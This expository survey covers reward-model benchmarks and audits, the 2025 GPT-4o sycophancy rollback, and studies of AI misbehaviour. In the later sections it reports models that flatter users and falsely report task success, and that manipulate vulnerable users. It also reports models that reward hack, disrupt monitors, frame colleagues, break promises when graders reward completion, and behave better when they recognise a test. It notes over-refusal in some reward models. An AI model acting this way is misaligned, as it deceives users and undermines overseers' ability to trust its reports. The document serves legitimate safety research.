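Scores from different groups aren't directly comparable. Each group's scale has its own arbitrary zero, and the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently the group's members prefer one to the other. A group whose members all find an answer mildly annoying can show a larger gap than a group that is divided over a serious harm. To measure the harm, a developer would have to ask people how badly an answer would affect them, as well as which answer they prefer.

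## Tests and audits of reward models

Researchers usually check a reward model by giving it pairs of answers, one known to be better, and counting how often it scores that one higher. Until 2024, they mostly took the pairs from earlier RLHF projects such as Anthropic's. People disagree so often about those pairs that reward models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public benchmark for reward models, with 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. People had verified which answer in each pair was better.

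### RewardBench's safety pairs

The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the better answer correctly refuses the request. In the other 250, the better answer helps with a harmless request that contains alarming words. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get 66% of the pairs right, so a single safety percentage can hide a serious fault.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests: refusal scored higher | Harmless requests: help scored higher | Safety score |
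|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 94.8% | 54.3% |

ArmoRM and Qwen do equally well on dangerous requests, but Qwen also prefers a refusal for most of the harmless ones. UltraRM prefers the helpful answer almost regardless of the request. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

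These pairs are fairly clear-cut. The benchmark also compares only answers to the same prompt, so, unlike the accuracy test of Safe RLHF's cost model, it can't measure how well a cutoff score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Lambert and colleagues also plotted the scores and found that few reward models centred them on zero.

### RewardBench 2 and RMB

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. Nearly all items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model in the published table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gets 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. In June 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* still used both benchmarks to test language-model judges.

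Safety is one of the easiest parts of the benchmark. Skywork scored 96.7%, or about 15 mistakes in 450 items, and the model with the highest safety score in the table, 96.9%, scored only 75.3% overall. But Skywork still ranked some unsafe answers first in the safety-hacking experiment, where it chose from up to 256 answers instead of four.

The test may also miss over-refusal, which the original benchmark detected in Qwen. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as one answer that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. If the first is always correct, a reward model that favours refusals regardless of the request would get every item right.

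*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts from real conversations and covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale, so some pairs contain two harmless answers, one better than the other. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did best on the harmlessness pairs, at 81.4%. It got 68.2% on a best-of-n version, where a model has to prefer the best answer to every other answer on a list. ArmoRM, which scored 92.2% on RewardBench's safety section, got 66.3% of the pairs and 49.7% of the lists right.

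Part of the drop comes from noisier labels. Human annotators agreed with the recorded choice on 78.0% of a sample of RMB's harmlessness pairs, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench. GPT-4o may also have benefited because a closely related model produced the labels. Even so, a reward model can evidently be good at distinguishing refusals from harmful text and much worse at finer judgements.

Across all 19 reward models in Zhou and colleagues' main results, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlate positively, at about 0.67. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models trade helpfulness against harmlessness, because the correlation was −0.57 among their top ten models. But picking the top ten can create a negative correlation by itself, since a model that is weak on one aim needs to be strong on the other to make the list.

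### Benchmark accuracy and the trained model

Developers mostly care about how a language model behaves after training, and the evidence that reward model benchmarks predict this is mixed. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general knowledge. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. The link was much weaker when they used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high scorers barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different language model than the policy had. The team considers accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

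In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) also trained policies with several reward models, then had people compare the policies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that did worse in the votes. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that RewardBench scores did not predict well how reward models would perform at choosing among five answers.

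Very little of this evidence concerns safety. The best-of-16 tests contained no set of harmful requests, and Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from the human votes in their benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used harmful requests, and their benchmark's rankings correlated positively with the results, but they did not train any policies. A reward model's safety accuracy of 97% is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained on its scores will be safe.

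### Scoring every one-word answer

Benchmarks cover only the answers that somebody thought to include. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a single-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

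Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, yet the models' average scores over the tokens they shared ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, so a cut-off chosen for one model would be meaningless for another. Two models from the same developer also ranked words differently. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest score to "freedom", and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of program code.

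Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website whose 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. This means two reward models would put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model would match the human order about 65% of the time. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

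Some of the biases bear directly on safety:

- Reward models agreed with people less about the worst items than about the best. The correlation was 0.08 for the bottom 100 and 0.19 for the top 100. Most of the models placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, substantially higher.
- On the "greatest thing" question, scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones. When the question was about the *worst* thing, the pattern reversed on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking raters for the better answer, never the worse one, leaves reward models less sensitive to bad answers. This might do little harm in training, which pushes towards high scores, but a safety cut-off depends on the low end.
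- Common words tended to score higher. After the team allowed for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best thing" and eight for "worst thing".
- People ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models' average rank was about 6,600th. A search for the lowest-scoring short answers turned up "Jews" for both the greatest thing and the worst thing.

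The last result suggests that the reward model was penalising any mention of the group, whatever the question. Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training may be responsible, if the names of minority groups appear mostly in answers annotators rejected. A safety score with this fault would give lower marks to harmless answers about those groups.

The human ranking is a rough standard, since the website's users are not a representative sample and they could also see pictures. One-word answers are very different from what chatbots normally write, and the team didn't train any policies to see whether the biases carried over to them.

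### Values from the base model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so some of its values may come from that model rather than from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with 54 versions of the one-word question and existing published lists of words for "agency" (such as "success") and "communion" (such as "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Before any reward training, the underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words.

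The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

Two developers could therefore use the same annotators, instructions and data and still get different scores because they started from different language models. Agency and communion aren't safety rules, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether judgements of harm shift in the same way.

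### Reward Auditor

A reward model can also rank a pair of answers correctly but be close to reversing the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks for this by measuring confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins. If two answers score 2.1 and 0.7, the confidence is 80%. If rewording them without changing their meaning moves the scores to 1.6 and 1.1, the confidence falls to 62%, but a benchmark would count the ranking as correct both times.

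The audit applies one kind of change to a whole set of pairs and records the drop in confidence for each. If the change had no real effect, drops and rises would be equally likely. The method therefore flips the signs of the recorded drops at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. It also reports an effect size:

effect size = average drop / standard deviation of the drops

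If the drops follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.5 means that confidence fell for about 69% of pairs. Because the audit runs many tests at once, it includes a correction to limit false alarms.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models using ten kinds of change. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the answers. On ordinary chat, translating the answers significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, had effect sizes of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms. Confidence fell much less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

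The team takes this as a sign that reward models rely more on particular words than on meaning. That is plausible for synonyms, but translation also tests how well a model knows the other language, and clumsy rewording can make a good answer worse.

To see whether the results matter for training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones. They used each reward model to train one policy on clean data and another on altered data, and GPT-4o compared the two. The higher a reward model's effect sizes, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Using only the extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all 26 models, and the experiment covered general conversation, not safety.

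### Length and style

The best-known bias of this kind favours long answers. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between length and reward. But length is a poor guide to quality. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that scored answers by length alone on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. It was right 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on one set of coding problems, while the best reward model averaged 69%. Two other reward models did worse than chance on the coding problems, at 44% and 49%. A bias towards longer answers could explain those scores, but so could other faults.

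The effect of style varies a lot between reward models. In the Reward Auditor tests, expanding the answers significantly lowered confidence in only four of the 26 models, and reformatting them with headings and lists did so in nine. For SOLAR-10.7B, the effect sizes were 0.77 and 0.91, the largest in the chat results. Formatting shouldn't move a safety score in either direction, but the test checks only for lost confidence. Skywork therefore passed even though both changes made it more confident, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49.

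Balancing the training data by length helps only partly, according to research that Christian and colleagues reviewed in 2025. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang propose a more general correction that doesn't require knowing the bias in advance. A language model writes a harmless answer, choosing at each step, from its likely next words, the one that the reward model scores lowest. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. For example, a warning about bombs might get a low score because it puts "DANGEROUS" in capitals. A second search finds bad answers that score too high.

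They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, added the mistakes to the data as new pairs and retrained it. They then tested it on answers with padding, capitals, repeated phrases or misspelled harmful words. Robustness improved by an average of 35 to 45% on Anthropic's comparisons and BeaverTails, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. The reward model still made some mistakes on the altered answers. Changes like these are easy to generate automatically, whereas a bias towards flattery is harder to test because flattery depends on what the user wants to hear.

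### ArmoRM's "safety" score

ArmoRM, which did very well on RewardBench's safety pairs, ought to be easier to audit because it first gives each answer 19 separate scores with labels such as "helpfulness", "honesty" and "safety". A small network then weights the scores according to the prompt, and the final score is their weighted sum. An informal 2026 audit examined whether the labels are accurate.

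In only 52% of 800 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset was the safety score higher for the answer that people had preferred. On RewardBench it was right 85% of the time overall, 87% on dangerous requests and 95% on offensive ones. The auditor concludes that the safety score works, but that Anthropic's pairs can't show this because their answers differ in too many ways at once. The low result is probably also due to the poor quality of many of the "harmless" answers, which Chehbouni and colleagues had documented. The auditor also used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons may be unusual.

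The safety score did well on RewardBench, but it seems to measure a mixture of safety and general quality. An answer could therefore fall below a pass line because of bad arithmetic. The score also picked the better answer in 81% of the mathematics pairs, where neither answer is dangerous. On 200 pairs from another dataset, chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the safety score was right 71% of the time and the helpfulness score 67%. Across the answers to Anthropic's prompts, the safety score correlated at 0.86 with the honesty score and 0.71 with the helpfulness score.

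The auditor describes the broader conclusions about safety as speculative, and notes that ArmoRM's developers had used RewardBench, so one might expect good results on it. The audit covers only the separate scores, and the combined score can still rank answers well when its parts are poorly labelled. But a developer who wanted to report the "safety" score on its own would first have to test it on pairs of answers that differ in safety and little else.

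## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of good answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. They show how a reward and a release test can both miss the same fault.

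### The update and its reversal

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates ChatGPT's models. After imitation training, it uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

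The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

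### Known and suspected causes

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, on 2 May, was more specific about the changes but more cautious about their effects. OpenAI knew that it had added the thumbs signal alongside other changes and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but it described its explanation of how the changes led to the sycophancy as an "early assessment".

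OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which would be the most direct test.

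An example with invented numbers shows how the suspected mechanism could work. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8.

| Weight on the user signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy at the lower weight gives the honest answer about 4.5 times as often as the flattering one. At the higher weight, it gives the flattering answer about 20 times as often as the honest one, even though the primary signal still favours the honest answer by the same margin.

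### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

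OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in its release process measured it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Test results were good, but a few testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on a reward based on such ratings. A bigger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether they were approving of flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not separately measure how often the model broke that rule, so it could miss the problem while the reward and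 user satisfaction both rose.

### Agreeable answers in preference data

Ordinary preference data can also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the team fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended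 to prefer truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared three kinds of answer: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and convincing agreement. The answers that agreed were very polished because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 samples.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure may partly reflect a bias towards longer and more detailed answers. The 45% figure is stronger evidence that the reward model could rate a persuasive falsehood as a good answer, because both answers in that comparison gave reasons.

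Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeable answers with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. These workers had not stated the misconception themselves, whereas a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is often rating a reply to their own opinion, and so could well favour agreement more strongly.

Optimising for the reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the team measured, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In a harder test, the team told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and selected the one the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared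 with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers above sycophantic ones. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a sycophantic answer first even though a truthful one was available.

Agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they examined three preference datasets. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

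| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right. But on false moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its users judge answers to their own prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so they could not show how much sycophancy the preferences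 would produce.

Researchers found that an AI grader can also push a model towards sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. For 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

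### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined how training on users' ratings could affect a language model. The researchers used language models to play the users and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

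In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them because they rated it well when it did. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had already been through safety training.

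The team then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An A/B test that averages ratings over all users would hardly detect this. The harmful model might even score higher, because the people it harmed rated it well.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' results on safety tests. Using language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that such training can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does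 with real users.

### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

Human checks can also become less reliable after RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. On a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer to a question about a long passage was correct. On a coding task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

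The team trained two reading models, one with a reward model built from judgements of this kind of task and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The coding model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
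|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Coding, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall, people approved the trained models' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. The reading models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra errors.

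Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but the training set-up had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was given no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near chance.

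According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said the missing information was an intended part of the design, since real evaluators often lack the time to check long documents. The critics reply that the paper never mentioned it. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the coding model. Carroll, who also co-led the thumbs experiment, and his co-authors accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

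RLHF seems to be able to make wrong answers more convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. How often this happens in a well-built system is unknown. A developer who uses human labels to check a reward score should still give evaluators enough time and the relevant documents, and measure the evaluators' errors again after training.

### What OpenAI changed

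After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and formally treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions or imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. By the time of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

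### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. On conversations resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 (lower is better), compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users.

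OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so part of the measured improvement on similar conversations could come from a shift to flattery that the grader missed. The measurement on real traffic avoids artificial prompts, but the card gives only the relative fall, not the share of answers that were still sycophantic or the grader's error rates. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that a further update, made after work with more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%.

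In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta gave 3,298 prompts to 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The share of answers that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% (about six answers) to 47.88%, depending on the model. The average was 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed very open to it. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test examples, so small differences between models may not be meaningful, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be grading error alone.

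The comparison also supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made almost no difference. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding separated the profile from the prompt. Still, a developer who tests for sycophancy with memory off could underestimate it for users who have memory on.

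## Models that learn what the grader rewards

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have come to flatter users more simply because flattery scored well, without the model having any notion of a reward. A more capable model can also learn what its grader is likely to reward and act on that, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. The grader can be a reward model during training, a judge in a safety test or a monitor during deployment.

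Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without representing a grader. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it predicts that the grader will reward good work. It then behaves the same as a model that aims to do what the developer wants, until the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

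In one test, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should return an even number and answered 4.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outside researchers could not repeat this on Claude because they had neither the model's weights nor the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore tried to reproduce the result on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

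Researchers trained the models on programming-contest problems and checked each solution with automated tests. They deliberately left three ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In one setting, they described these loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they left the loopholes out of the prompt but had first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described them.

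All four models learned to cheat in the first setting at most KL penalty strengths. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat in the second. The team then measured other misconduct in the Olmo models, with two training runs for each.

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
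| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The team gives 12.8% as the overall rate for the first run, which equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's version. The average over the four tests in the table is 19%. Neither average is much use here, because nearly all the misconduct comes from one test. A developer who only asked the model questions would have found misconduct in a few per cent of answers and missed that the model framed a colleague two times out of three.

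Good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in other settings. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might follow rough rules about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training. If a developer uses chat prompts for both RLHF and the safety evaluation, the evaluation tests the model in the setting where training was most likely to work.

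Cheating doesn't explain all of the misconduct in these models. Training on the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made Olmo 32B and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehave more. Anthropic had not seen this in its own models. Olmo 7B's misconduct also rose slightly in a control run without loopholes, so its increase is less certain than Olmo 32B's. When the team combined the documents with the hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but misbehaved significantly less than before. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but did not consistently spread to other misconduct. They suggest that with only three loopholes, a model can memorise each one without learning a general habit of cheating.

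One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers write the training prompt to permit or even request the cheat. Cheating then conflicts less with the model's instructions, which might keep it from spreading into general misconduct. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, some forbidding the cheat and some encouraging it. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest when it was asked to. The effects on other misconduct were less clear than in Anthropic's results, and the model misbehaved most often on the monitor and colleague tests after training with inoculation prompts. Højmark and colleagues consider the technique a partial remedy that can still lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

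A KL penalty of 0.02 did not stop the Olmo models from learning to cheat, but it had an unexpected effect on their written reasoning. They more often wrote about solving the problem properly before cheating anyway, whereas without the penalty they more often mentioned the cheat. The comparison rests on very few runs, but it suggests that developers may not be able to tell how a model earned its reward by reading its reasoning.

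Golechha and colleagues also tested 24 opening lines for the prompt. In an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat, lines about being evaluated reduced misconduct more than lines telling it to behave ethically. The effects were small, and the team tested only two models. If the effects are real, some of the good behaviour in safety tests depends on the model recognising the test.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

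To measure reward-seeking, researchers have to change what a model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it, or recognise the test and do whatever it expects the evaluator to prefer.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on synthetic documents, as Golechha and colleagues had done with the loopholes. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never how an AI model behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The team calls information a "belief" if a model can recite it and also acts on it.

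The researchers first taught models that one party preferred a certain coding style, then checked how often the models used it. This attempt failed because the models used the style about equally often whichever party was said to prefer it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

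So the team set two parties against each other. Suppose f is the habit of writing a list in one line instead of building it with a loop. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers f and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Then

grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and users has a gap near zero, and one that favours users over the grader has a negative gap. The swap also cancels out any general tendency to use f, since both copies start with it.

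When a habit is already very common or very rare, the gap in percentages tends to be small, so the paper mostly compares log odds.

The team applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an OpenAI training run for o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They trained a separate copy for each combination of style, pair of parties and direction, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint.

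The models sided with the grader more as training went on, averaged over 14 coding tests. The gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

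Because a choice between two kinds of quotation mark is harmless, the team repeated the experiment with a conflict between honesty and task completion. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, but can only finish its coding task by using it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded completion by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task done.

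| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one.

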